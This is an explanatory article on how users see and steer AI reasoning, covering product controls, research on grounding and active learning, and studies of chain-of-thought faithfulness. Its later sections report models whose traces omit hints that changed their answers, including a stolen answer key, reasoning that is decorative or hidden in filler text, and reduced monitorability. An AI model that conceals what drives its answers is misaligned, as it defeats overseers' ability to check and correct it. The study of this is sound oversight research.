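# Intervening in AI reasoning versus reviewing it afterwards: effects on human judgement

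## What can a user see of an AI's reasoning, and what can the user change?

Many AI systems now write out intermediate text before they answer, and some also search the web, run programs or edit files along the way. Developers show users part of this process. Some users can intervene while it runs, but others can only read it, either as it unfolds or afterwards. Researchers in human–computer interaction study this difference because users who notice a mistake during the work can sometimes correct it then, instead of having to decide afterwards whether to accept the finished answer. The difference also matters for AI safety because many proposals for human oversight assume that someone can see what an AI system is doing and do something about it.

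### Reasoning traces, trace summaries and action traces

A language model generates text piece by piece, and each new piece depends on the text before it. Reasoning models generate intermediate working before the answer, so the answer builds on that working. This intermediate text is the *reasoning trace*, also called the chain of thought.

Suppose a woman asks an assistant which train to take to a wedding. In its reasoning trace, the assistant might work back from the start of the ceremony, compare two connections and choose the 11:05. Traces can be long even for small questions, and *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes them as verbose and tedious to review. Many products instead show a *trace summary*, a shortened rewrite that may be only a line such as "Comparing departure times".

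If the assistant is an agent, a system that uses software tools to act over several steps, it also leaves an *action trace*, which is a record of the tools it called, the pages it opened and the files it changed. In the wedding example, the action trace might show that the agent opened the weekday timetable. The reasoning trace could then contain correct arithmetic on the wrong departure times, and the summary could be accurate but incomplete. Someone who read only the reasoning trace or the summary would have little chance of noticing the error.

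### Timing, power and detail

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, surveyed what the interfaces of agents contain. They analysed 22 systems, some of them commercial products and some research prototypes. Each system had to be publicly available and interactive, work in several steps, and call tools or execute actions. Three of the authors collected screenshots of the interface elements, and the team grouped these into six recurring design patterns:

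- visible thoughts, plans and actions, which users can trace in real time or afterwards;
- control transfer, in which the user interrupts the agent or takes over the task;
- watch mode, in which the agent needs the user's direct supervision, for instance on a banking site;
- rules that the user sets, such as when the agent must ask for approval;
- memory that the user can inspect and edit;
- sandboxes, closed-off computing environments that the interface marks as such.

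The 2025 list is meant as a starting point. Its first pattern is too broad for studying judgement because it covers traces read live, traces read the next day, and plans the user can edit before the agent carries them out. Three separate dimensions are easier to work with.

*Timing* is whether the user sees the process live or afterwards.

*Power* is what the user can do with the reasoning trace. The user may be able to read it, navigate it (jump between steps, fold parts away) or query it by asking what a step meant. None of these changes the run. Other powers change what the system produces. The user may be able to edit the reasoning, as in Hippo, a prototype by Pang and colleagues that displays it as an editable tree and pauses for the user's input. The user may also be able to stop the run, redirect it with a message or *fork* it, which means returning to an earlier step, changing something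 and continuing from there.

*Detail* can be a status label ("Searching…"), a summary or the full text. Feng and colleagues warn that too little detail can undermine oversight and too much can overwhelm the user.

Users can have three kinds of visibility into an AI's reasoning, depending on when they see it and whether they can change it. With *interactive visibility*, they see the reasoning as it happens and can change its course. With *live read-only visibility*, they see it as it happens but can't change it. With *retrospective visibility*, they see it only as a finished record. The table gives an example of each main combination of timing and control.

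| Timing | Power | Example | Detail on display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | Read | A long ChatGPT run that its user could watch but not correct | Thinking details |
| Live | Stop or redirect | Work, an agent by the French company Mistral AI | To-do list and chain of thought |
| Live | Edit | Hippo | Reasoning steps as a tree |
| Afterwards | Read | A shared snapshot of a chat with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Conversation without tool calls |
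| Afterwards | Navigate | A viewer that steps through a finished reasoning trace | Full text, one step at a time |
| Afterwards | Fork | The rewind menu in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | The user's earlier prompts |

### Three borderline cases

A user who can read a model's reasoning as it streams but can't change it is closer to reviewing than to intervening, although watching can feel like taking part. A post on OpenAI's community forum, *Thinking details interruption*, describes an example. Two minutes into a run in ChatGPT's Pro mode, the user saw the model make a bad assumption and then "watched as the entire process slowly went awry". The user asked for a way to delete the assumption or redirect the run. Without one, they could use what they had learned only in the next prompt. A stop button moves the user slightly towards intervening, because it gives them some power over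 the run, but it only saves waiting time and doesn't correct the assumption.

Late in 2025, OpenAI began letting users of GPT-5 Pro and Deep Research click "Update" during a run to add context without starting over, according to TechRadar's *You can now interrupt ChatGPT as it learns to take feedback*. This let users influence a run in progress, whether or not the text they could see had changed. A live view doesn't guarantee that users pay attention, however. Feng and colleagues warn that users in watch mode may grow complacent or distracted, and compare them to drivers who must keep their hands on the wheel under Tesla's Full Self-Driving, but they did not test this concern on users.

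The word "interactive" can also mislead when a display lets a reader click through a finished reasoning trace step by step, fold sections away or highlight the numbers that a step relies on. An interface designer would rightly call this interactive, but the reader's position is still retrospective because no click alters the trace or the answer. A simple test is whether anything the reader clicks could change the answer. Querying usually leaves the answer unchanged too. If the woman asks why the assistant chose the 11:05, it writes new text about a choice it has already made. If her question leads the assistant to look again and name another train, that is a new run.

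Forking is harder to classify as review or intervention, because the run is over but the user can still return to an earlier point and take it in a different direction. The user reviews the run up to the fork and intervenes from there. Unlike someone watching live, the user has the advantage of knowing how the first attempt turned out.

How much a fork can change depends on where it can start and what it can undo. Claude Code creates a checkpoint at every prompt the user sends and lists those prompts in its rewind menu. The user can restore the conversation, the code or both to any of these points, or branch off and keep the original session intact. The user can therefore fork only from a prompt, not from the steps the agent took in between. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes VibeTrace, a research prototype that allows a fork from any earlier action.

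Rewinding also undoes only some of an agent's actions. Claude Code restores files that its own editing tools changed, but not files that terminal commands changed, and usually not files that subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts) edited. Rewinding to an earlier message also doesn't reverse effects outside the computer, such as a ticket purchase.

### What products show and allow in late 2026

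Product interfaces change from month to month, and developers are not obliged to keep a given control. Feng and colleagues favour regulating these design patterns partly because a developer might otherwise drop one out of convenience, under market pressure or after an unfavourable user test. The descriptions below come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI's own accounts of their products.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, in mid-2026 GPT-5.5 could begin a response with a short preamble outlining its approach. Users who had selected the Thinking option then saw a "Thinking trace" even when the reasoning was short. ChatGPT did not always show a trace when it switched to Thinking automatically. OpenAI does not specify there whether the trace is the model's raw text or a summary, so users cannot tell from the label how much of the reasoning is missing.

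OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) date the model's successor, GPT-6, to 7 October. GPT-6 can begin an answer while it is still reasoning or using tools, then add further findings without another prompt. This complicates timing, because a user may be reading a partial answer while still watching the model work. Since mid-October, GPT-6 Pro has also been able to divide a task among several agents that work in parallel. Users can follow the agents' progress in the conversation and open each completed task to see what the agent did, so they have both a live view and an action trace to review later.

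Someone who was not present may see much less. A user can share a static snapshot of a Codex chat, but OpenAI leaves out the tool calls and all command-line input and output. A colleague who reviews the work from the snapshot sees the conversation but almost none of the action trace. In the wedding example, the action trace is the record that contains the weekday timetable.

**Plans and approvals.** Codex in the terminal can explain its plan before it makes a change, and the user can approve or reject individual steps. OpenAI's *Codex CLI features* describes three approval modes. In the default mode, the agent can read and edit files and run commands within the working directory, but it asks before going outside that directory or using the network. In read-only mode, it changes nothing until the user has approved a plan. With full access, it does not ask for approval. According to OpenAI,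 the Codex app also has a command that turns on a separate mode for planning multi-step work.

Mistral AI's Work has no upfront plan for the user to approve, according to the company's *Safety and approvals*. It starts at once, and the user watches a list of steps appear and get ticked off, with the chain of thought alongside. The user can therefore influence Work only during the run, and only if they are still there.

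The system can also start a pause. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, ChatGPT's agent mode stops when it needs clarification or confirmation, and the user can also interrupt it. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, additional monitoring checks for cases where an agent may have misread its instructions. ChatGPT may then pause or stop the conversation so that the user can review it and decide how to proceed. This means the user doesn't have to watch everything, but it helps only with problems that the monitoring detects.

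**Messages during a run.** Codex has separate keys for intervening and following up. While the agent is working, Enter adds a new instruction to the current turn, and Tab holds it for the next one. An instruction such as "use the Saturday timetable" can redirect the work if the user sends it with Enter, but has to repair the work afterwards if the user sends it with Tab.

Other products offer similar controls but are less precise about when a message takes effect. Users of Mistral's Work can ask it to skip a step or do something differently, and it applies the change to the steps that follow. In ChatGPT's Work mode, an agent for longer tasks, users can review progress, answer questions, change direction and approve important actions, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*. It is less clear whether users can still intervene in ordinary chat. They could add instructions while GPT-5.5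 was reasoning, but the later help page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, does not mention the option. OpenAI's *Model guidance* describes a version for programmers, "mid-turn steering" for GPT-6, in which an application sends a correction while the model works and the system keeps the work it has already completed.

That last provision addresses one of the design problems in Feng and colleagues' survey. How well an interruption works depends on how the system handles unfinished work, so a developer has to decide whether the agent should abort at once, complete the current step or roll back.

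**Going back.** Claude Code has a rewind menu. Codex lets the user step back through earlier messages with the Escape key, edit one and fork from there. ChatGPT has a "Branch in a new chat" option under each response.

The controls in these guides let users send messages, give approvals, and stop or branch a run, but they don't let users rewrite a sentence of the reasoning trace. Hippo does offer that control. When developers advertise that users can steer a model's thinking, they usually mean that users can send it another message.

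### Terms for judging the result

Whether any of this improves human judgement depends on what counts as improvement, and four terms recur in the research.

*Overreliance* is accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. The woman overrelies if she sets out for the 11:05 and it does not run on Saturdays. Rejecting a correct answer is also a mistake, so researchers often speak of *appropriate reliance*. Pang and colleagues quote a definition: "relying on the AI when it's correct, and relying on yourself when it's not".

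*Calibration* is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. The woman is well calibrated if, when she is 90 per cent sure of her train, she catches a suitable one about nine times in ten. A fluent reasoning trace could make her more confident without changing any of her choices, which would make her calibration worse.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a reasoning trace reflects what produced the answer. A trace may give the arrival time as the reason for choosing the 11:05 train. If the model would have chosen whichever train was at the top of the search results, the trace is unfaithful, however sensible it sounds. Feng and colleagues note that the benefits of visible reasoning, such as spotting unsafe behaviour and knowing when to trust an agent, depend on faithfulness. Faithfulness is separate from timing and power, because a user can fully control a trace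 that has little to do with the answer.

*Complementarity* means that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. Suppose a woman is choosing a train with the help of an AI assistant. The assistant can compare every connection in seconds, but the woman has *private knowledge*, which is relevant information that the assistant lacks. She knows that her grandmother is coming too and can't manage the stairs at the station where they would have to change. Say she would pick a workable train 70% of the time on her own, and the assistant would 80% of the time. If together they pick one 75% of the time, the assistant has helped her, but she would have done better to always follow its choice. They would have to succeed more than 80% of the time to achieve complementarity.

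## Why might taking part teach a person more than reading the record?

People often understand a process better when they take part in it than when they only watch or listen. Psychologists were studying this difference in conversations and laboratory learning tasks long before AI systems displayed their reasoning. Their experiments suggest several reasons why a user who can intervene in an AI's reasoning might understand it better than someone who reads the record. But the participants were dealing with other people or artificial puzzles, so the experiments can't show how large the difference is with AI.

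### Being able to speak up

People in conversation keep checking that they have understood each other, which psychologists call *grounding*. They continue until both believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes. In an example from *Grounding in communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991), Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara doesn't catch the question and says "have a car?", and she answers no only after Alan says "yeah".

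Grounding adds to the pair's *common ground*, the information that both people have and that both know they share. Clark and Bangerter (2004), in *Changing Ideas about Reference*, say that some of it comes from belonging to the same communities and some from what two people have discussed or seen together. If June has told David about her afternoon walk, she can later call it "the walk" and he will know which one she means, but someone who hears only the later remark has to work it out.

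A listener who can't tell what a speaker means can ask. In an experiment that Clark and Bangerter describe, a student handed people on the Stanford campus a photograph of four types of flower and asked them the colour of "this flower". When one flower stood out slightly, people named its colour straight away 55% of the time and otherwise asked which flower he meant. When none stood out, they answered straight away only 15% of the time. Someone reading the same question in a transcript could not have asked and would have had to guess.

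Schober and Clark (1989), in *Understanding by addressees and overhearers*, tested whether this ability matters when everyone hears the same words. One person, the director, told another, the matcher, how to arrange twelve tangrams, abstract figures made from simple geometric shapes. The pair repeated the task with the same figures over several rounds. Overhearers listened to the conversation, on tape in the first experiment, and tried to arrange the figures too, but couldn't ask the director anything.

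The overhearers did worse than the matchers, although still far better than chance, so the words were not all that mattered. Overhearers who started listening in the third round also did worse than those who heard the whole game.

The likely explanation is that directors and matchers fitted the conversation to each other. A matcher who recognised a figure early could say so, and the director could move on even if an overhearer had not found it. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024), a paper on modelling dialogue, gives a similar explanation: people make up their words as they go, relying on what the participants already share.

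Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues, in *Idiosyncratic but not opaque* (2025), tested outsiders in a position closer to that of someone reading a reasoning trace. Sixty people each read 60 chat transcripts from earlier tangram games and chose which of twelve figures the players were describing, earning a small bonus for each correct answer. They were right 62% of the time, against 8.3% for random guessing. Boyce and colleagues used the original matchers' accuracy as the ceiling.

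Outsiders did slightly worse on the last round than on the first, perhaps because players had by then had time to develop private nicknames for the figures. This drop was uncertain in this experiment and clearer in a second one with 60 more people. Some figures were much easier to identify than others, and these differences mattered more than differences between readers. So a record can make good sense to someone who wasn't there and still lose a good deal, and how much it loses depends heavily on what it describes.

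How people read the record also matters. In earlier studies that Boyce and colleagues review, outsiders did better when they heard descriptions in their original order than in reverse, and when the descriptions came from one game instead of a mixture of ten. A reviewer who jumps to the end of a long trace, or reads only a few extracts, loses some of that advantage.

Being able to speak may matter less to a listener than whether the speaker takes them into account. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) compared silent side participants, who belonged to the conversation but said nothing, with people who only heard it, and found that speakers treated those who only heard it much like newcomers. A corpus analysis by Eshghi and Healey (2007), summarised in *It Couldn't Help But Overhear*, found that side participants understood almost as well as the people being addressed, and that overhearers understood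 less. A user who silently watches an AI might likewise follow it well if the system adapted its explanations to them, but they are an overhearer if the trace would be the same for any reader.

Clark and Krych (2004) asked directors to guide builders through assembling Lego models. Builders made many more errors when they worked from audiotaped instructions than when they could talk with the director. Pairs who could talk were slower when the director couldn't see the builder's workspace. An AI assistant is often in that director's position, because it can't see what the user knows. The woman on her way to the wedding can tell the assistant about her grandmother and the stairs while it is comparing trains, but if she reads the comparison afterwards, the assistant will have made it without that information.

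Overhearers do benefit when somebody else asks the questions. Experiments by Fox Tree (1999, also cited in *It Couldn't Help But Overhear*) showed that people follow instructions more easily when they overhear a dialogue than a monologue. The listener in the dialogue may ask what the overhearer wanted to know. If the same holds for AI, a reviewer should find it easier to follow a session in which a colleague questioned the assistant than an uninterrupted reasoning trace.

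Grounding works only if the listener notices that something is unclear and says so, and the speaker then responds. This requires attention, but people who supervise automated systems often lose track of what those systems are doing. A user who has stopped following the reasoning won't know when to interrupt.

### Choosing what to find out

Someone who takes part can also decide what to find out next. Gureckis and Markant (2012), in *Self-Directed Learning*, review several reasons this might help. Learners can concentrate on information they don't yet have, can uncover things that passive observation would never show them, and may remember the material better. Gureckis and Markant add that researchers still don't understand the limits of these advantages well.

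It is hard to test whether choosing itself helps people learn, because people who choose what to look at also see different information. Researchers deal with this by *yoking* learners, which means letting one person choose and then showing a second person the same information in the same order. If the person who chose still learns more, the information alone can't explain the difference.

Markant and Gureckis (2014), in *Is it better to select or to receive?*, used this method in a task where people learned to sort items into categories. Some learners selected their own items, others received items they had not chosen, and yoked learners saw the sequence that a selecting learner had produced. They proposed that choosing helps because people pick items that test their own current idea, rather than because it makes them more motivated and attentive. On their account, the resulting sequence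 suits the person who chose it better than it suits anyone else.

Suppose Ana and Ben are learning which mushrooms in a made-up collection are poisonous. Ana suspects the large ones, so she asks about mushrooms of intermediate size until she finds the size at which they become poisonous. Ben sees the same mushrooms in the same order, but he suspects that the poisonous ones differ in colour. Ana chooses mushrooms to test her idea, so Ben may learn nothing about his, however closely he pays attention.

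The results depended on the learner's role and the structure of the problem. This fits the explanation based on Ana's and Ben's different ideas better than one based on attention alone, since more attention should help with most problems. It also implies that choosing one's own tests helps when the idea behind them is close to the truth, but can impair learning when it isn't. If the poison depended on size and colour together, Ana could use all her questions to test size and end up knowing less than someone who had seen a random selection.

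MacDonald and Frank (2016) replicated the experiment, then ran another that varied the order of active and passive training. Active training led to better learning of the concept in both experiments.

Category learning involves finding out which things go together, but to understand an AI's reasoning, a user also needs to know what leads to what. Other experiments have tested this kind of learning more directly. In *The Advantage of Timely Intervention*, Lagnado and Sloman (2004) gave people uncertain data about a causal chain, in which one event leads to a second and the second leads to a third. Some people only observed the events, while others could intervene in them. Everyone then chose the causal model they thought most likely to have produced the data.

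People who intervened chose the right model more often than those who only observed. Lagnado and Sloman's second and third experiments ruled out better information as the explanation. The fourth supported a simpler explanation, that people treat whatever changes just after they act as the effect of their action. Someone reading a finished record can't use that cue, because none of the changes in it followed their own actions.

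People learn more about a causal system from interventions they choose than from ones they are told to make. They also learn less from watching someone else's interventions, but the loss is smaller when the sequence makes it easier to see how that person chose them. So if a user wants a colleague to learn from a series of edits to an AI's reasoning, it would help to record why they made each one.

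The tests also have to be well chosen. *Active Causal Structure Learning in Continuous Time* (2023) reports two experiments in which people intervened in systems where events kept unfolding. Their accuracy depended on how informative their data were and how complicated they were to interpret. People tended to balance the two, choosing and timing their interventions to produce evidence that was both useful and simple. A user who changes three steps of a reasoning trace at once and gets a new answer can't tell which change was responsible.

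### Changing a step to see whether the answer depends on it

An intervention can also provide evidence that observation alone would not. A falling barometer is a sign of rain, unless someone has pushed the needle down by hand. *The causal psycho-logic of choice* states the general principle that once someone brings about an event by intervening, the event is no longer evidence of its normal causes. Intervening can therefore separate two things that usually occur together.

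Suppose the assistant's trace contains the step "the 11:05 is the last train that arrives in time", and the assistant then recommends the 11:05. The user wants to know whether that step led to the recommendation.

In world 1, S causes A. The assistant recommends the 11:05 with probability 0.9 if S is in the trace and with probability 0.1 if it isn't.

In world 2, the cause is a hidden shortcut. The 11:05 was at the top of the search results, which led the assistant both to write S and, with probability 0.9, to recommend the train. S has no effect on A.

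Someone who reads the trace sees S followed by A. If S is equally likely in both worlds, this doesn't favour either world, because A follows S with probability 0.9 in both. Reading a hundred more traces might not help. If the assistant in world 2 writes S only with the shortcut, and recommends the 11:05 just 10% of the time in those cases, S and A will appear together as often as they do in world 1.

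Now the user changes S in the trace to "the 11:05 arrives too late" and lets the assistant continue from there. In world 1, the assistant will probably recommend another train, because the step that led it to the 11:05 is gone. In world 2, it will probably still recommend the 11:05, because the edit doesn't affect the shortcut.

| What the user does and sees | Probability in world 1 | Probability in world 2 | Effect on the odds |
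|---|---|---|---|
| Reads S, then sees A | 0.9 | 0.9 | None |
| Reverses S and still sees A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 to 1 towards world 2 |
| Reverses S and A disappears | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 to 1 towards world 1 |

Under Bayes' rule, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities. If the user began with no preference between the worlds and A still appears, the odds become 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1, in favour of world 2, which is a probability of 90%. A user who started at 4 to 1 in favour of world 1 would move to 9 to 4 in favour of world 2, or about 69%. A second test with the same result would take the user who began with no preference to 81 to 1, as long as the two runs were independent.

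These numbers depend on a clean edit. If the user writes "the 11:05 is wrong, choose another", the assistant may comply whether or not S mattered, so its new answer won't show which is true. The assistant also has to continue from the altered step, because if it starts its reasoning again from the beginning, it may write S again.

A language model can answer the same question differently on separate runs, so a new answer after an edit may be due to chance rather than the edit. The cue that helped Lagnado and Sloman's participants would then mislead the user into attributing the change to the edit. Rerunning the unedited trace several times shows how often the answer changes without an edit.

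Finally, the step must affect the answer under at least one of the possibilities being considered. Reversing an irrelevant remark about the weather would not change the recommendation under either possibility, so the user would learn nothing about which is true. Researchers have separately tested whether the steps in models' real reasoning traces affect their answers.

A user who wasn't watching live can carry out the same test the next day by forking the finished run at S. A colleague who later reads a record of the test can make the same calculation, because the record contains the result of an intervention. The experiments on watching other people's interventions suggest that the colleague may still learn less than the person who chose the test.

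### Testing only what one already believes

An active learner can test only the possibilities that have occurred to them. If the woman suspects that the assistant has misjudged the arrival time, she will edit that and won't think to check the day of the week. Research on how people discover rules gives some support to this worry. People often run tests they expect to succeed if their current idea is right, even when success wouldn't rule out the alternatives.

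Other evidence suggests that people aren't so narrow. In *Self-directed learning favors local, rather than global, uncertainty*, Markant, Settles and Gureckis found that learners preferred to ask about items that would settle which of two possibilities was right, rather than items that were uncertain across all the possibilities. This isn't the best strategy by standard measures of the value of information, but it doesn't look like a search for confirmation, since a test between two ideas can count against either. People who intervene in causal systems seem to choose some tests that distinguish between ideas and others that merely fit the one they favour.

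This answers only part of the objection, because a learner who compares two possibilities must already have thought of both. An intervention can still surprise the user. If the user reverses S and the assistant still recommends the 11:05, the user learns that something other than S led to the answer, but not what it was. A reader with no theory to test may be more likely to find it, because the action trace includes pages that the user would never have asked about. That reader could notice the weekday timetable in the trace, but editing the arrival time would never reveal it.

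## Does the visible reasoning drive the answer?

An unfaithful reasoning trace can mislead people whether they review it or edit it. A reviewer may approve an answer because the trace is sound, even though something else produced the answer. A user who edits the trace may correct a step that the answer never depended on and get the same answer again.

Models do better on multi-step problems when they write out their working, which suggests that they use at least some of it. But Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Schrödinger's CoT* that working can also be written after the answer is reached. A person who has to show their working for 4 + 7 may simply remember that the answer is 11, then write down steps that justify it but didn't produce it. To find out how far this happens in models, researchers plant a hint and check whether the working mentions it, or change the working and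 check whether the answer changes too.

### Planting a hint

In the hint test, researchers record a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then ask the question again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether the new trace mentions the hint. If the trace gives only other reasons, it is missing something that changed the answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested six kinds of hint on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in 25% of Claude's traces and 39% of DeepSeek-R1's. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so length and detail did not show that a trace was complete. When further training led a model to exploit hints more often, the hints appeared in less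 than 2% of its traces.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured the wrong option, another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and another that the answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key. The answer switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases, and the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models didn't clearly acknowledge the hint more often.

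The rate of acknowledgement in the traces also depended on the kind of hint. It was 79.4% for the stolen answer key hint, but only 53.9% for the professor hint and 35.5% for the supposed earlier answer. This is a problem for ordinary users, who often mention what they or somebody else already thinks but rarely supply a stolen answer key.

These percentages depend heavily on how the traces are judged. Young's main judge was another language model, which decided whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models, gave a rate of 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor hint. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly double the figure from Chen and colleagues, and Young thinks more explicit hints are part of the reason. The tests show that traces often omit things that changed the answer, but they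 don't give a general faithfulness rate that a user could apply to the trace they are reading.

### Changing the trace

A trace that omits a hint may still contain steps that affect the answer. The hint could push a model towards an option that it then reaches through the steps it writes down. Researchers have to change those steps to test whether the answer depends on them.

In 2023, in work that Young reviews, Lanham and colleagues tested Claude models by cutting their reasoning traces short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing the text. If a model gives the same answer from half a trace as from the whole, it probably didn't need the second half. If an inserted mistake carries through to the answer, the answer depends on that step. The models' answers depended on the trace much more in some tasks than in others.

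*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports similar tests on 16 models, done one reasoning step at a time. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary for the answer, a pattern the paper calls "decorative" reasoning. Some models trained specifically to reason depended on their steps much more. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 54% of the steps were necessary on school mathematics problems.

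However, "decorative" may be too strong. Several of the tasks were easy enough for a model to solve without written working, and traces repeat themselves. If the assistant in the wedding example writes twice that the 11:05 arrives in time, deleting either sentence alone may not change the recommendation, even if deleting both would.

Models can also do useful work that never appears in the text. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports tests of 13 models with filler, text that has no bearing on the problem. Filler raised the accuracy of many of the models. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on one task and from 71.8% to 81.8% on another. A reader could learn nothing about the extra work from the filler. In a September 2026 document quoted by Gizmodo, OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, meaning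 how well someone can detect problems by reading it.

Outsiders can't easily run edit tests on some of the leading models. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 don't accept prefilled text, so a researcher can't write the start of a response and have the model continue it. Much of the evidence on edits therefore comes from smaller, open models.

### How often edits take hold

Editing a trace can steer a model only if the new text changes what comes next. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) reports results for four sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. The models had to combine information from several paragraphs, and the test used only questions they had answered correctly. One edit replaced every mention of the correct answer in the trace with the title of an irrelevant paragraph. The model still had all the evidence when it gave its final answer.

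This edit spoiled between 40% and 64% of the answers, depending on the model and the set of questions. But the model gave the inserted title as its answer in only 28% to 42% of cases. The other spoiled answers were wrong but did not match the inserted title. Deleting the step that most resembled the supporting evidence spoiled far fewer answers, between 5% and 16%.

So writing in a new conclusion had much more effect on the answer than removing a reason for the old one. This kind of steering is of limited use, because a user who already knows the right conclusion hardly needs the model to repeat it. A user who knows only that one of the reasons is wrong has less ability to change the answer.

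Edits have even less effect on the answer when the model can go on reasoning afterwards. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took 600 competition mathematics problems that all nine of their models could solve. They stopped each trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and altered it in one of seven ways. For example, they added a faulty step or an invented mathematical fact, or replaced a step with a paragraph from Wikipedia. The model then continued from each altered trace eight times.

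In most conditions, the models solved nearly every problem in a majority of those eight attempts. Science and logic problems gave similar results. Early edits did more damage than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least well. Recovery often began with a sentence such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right". Sentences expressing doubt became more common after these edits, then returned to their usual frequency within about five sentences.

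Accuracy fell most consistently when another model paraphrased the trace so far, an edit that kept the meaning and was supposed to be harmless. Sentences expressing doubt normally made up about 15% of a trace but only about 7% of the paraphrased text, and the models continued in the same assured style. For most models, the reasoning also became shorter. A user who tidies a rambling trace by cutting every "wait" and "let me check" might therefore make the answer worse without changing any facts.

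Both experiments started from questions the models had already answered correctly, so they measure how well a model recovers from a bad edit. Users mostly want to know how often a good edit rescues bad reasoning. One of the seven alterations is slightly closer to that case, because it added a correct step written by a different model. In an example that von Recum and colleagues print, the model checked the unfamiliar step, found it correct and continued from there, but its reasoning had already been heading towards the correct answer.

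It may be easier to change how a model reasons than what it concludes. In *Test-time Prompt Intervention*, Yang, Si and colleagues inserted short phrases between a model's reasoning steps, such as "Okay, moving on" to make progress or "Putting it together" to prompt a summary. Their system generated several continuations and used a score to choose one. On mathematics and science questions, the models matched or exceeded their usual accuracy with traces 40% to 50% of the original length. Fixed patterns of phrases worked less well, and accuracy dropped on the harder questions. A program decided when to intervene, so the results don't show whether a person reading along would choose good moments.

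### Why an unchanged answer is ambiguous

If a user changes a reasoning step and the answer stays the same, the answer may never have depended on that step, or the model may have corrected the change before answering.

Kang and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by having GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, add three-digit numbers in steps. They changed one digit in a step and checked whether the next number the model wrote reflected the change. On average, it did only 39.3% of the time. Even at the end of the trace, where the model only had to copy the finished sum, it copied the altered version about half the time and otherwise gave the original.

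After the change, the model continued freely. A person sorted 60 of the continuations, and a language model sorted all 3,072.

| What the model wrote after the altered digit | Share, sorted by hand | Share, sorted by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| It pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| It carried the error through to a wrong sum | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| It added a step that made the error look intended, then reached the right sum | 10.0% | 15.7% |
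| It reasoned with the error, then gave the right sum anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |

The final sum was wrong only when the model carried the error through. Someone who compared answers before and after the edit would usually see no difference, and might conclude that the model doesn't use its working. Reading the continuation helps, since a model that reasons with one number and reports another clearly isn't relying on what it wrote. An open correction is harder to interpret, because the model may have redone the addition and found the mistake, or it may already have had the right sum and written a correction to match.

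Another experiment suggests that editing a trace changes how the model uses it. As a model generates each piece of text, a mechanism called attention determines how much it draws on each earlier piece. Kang and colleagues recorded attention patterns from runs without edits and forced the model to use them on edited traces. For the addition step they examined, the altered number carried over 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when the model could adjust its attention as usual. A step may therefore matter in a normal run but seem irrelevant once someone edits it.

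This weakens the test in the wedding example, where an unchanged recommendation was 9-to-1 evidence that the step didn't matter. If repairs kept the recommendation the same 70% of the time even when the step normally mattered, the evidence would shrink to 9 to 7. A changed answer is more informative, as long as chance doesn't explain it.

Three-digit addition is a special case because the model can probably do much of it without written steps and can check any altered digit against the question. An assistant can't check whether the woman's grandmother can manage stairs, so it might be less likely to undo an edit to that detail, but these experiments don't test this.

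### Which steps do readers think mattered?

Most people who read a trace can't run any of these tests and have to judge from the text which steps led to which. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) measured how well people do this, using traces from DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model working on school mathematics problems. To find out which earlier sentences influenced a given sentence, the researchers deleted the earlier ones one at a time and had the model write the given sentence again. If its meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it.

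Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each. For each question, they saw a reasoning trace with one sentence and four earlier ones marked, and had to pick which of the four had influenced the later sentence. They also saw how the later sentence would have begun without the correct one. They chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%, and nobody reached 50%. People who took longer did no better, nor did those with a technical background. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same sentence, that choice was right only about 40% of the time.

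One problem shows how this can happen. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the marked sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters". The right choice is the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model started on something else. The earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint is a natural choice, but deleting it made no difference, presumably because the number was also in the question.

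The example also suggests a limit to the finding, because the test concerns what shaped the next sentence, and a remark like that one may have no effect on the final answer. A reader who overlooks it could still judge correctly whether James's total is right. But the low scores do undermine a reader's account of how the model got there, which somebody needs in order to choose a step to edit. Readers were right more often on DeepSeek-R1's traces (37.8% of the time) than on Qwen3's (20.9%).

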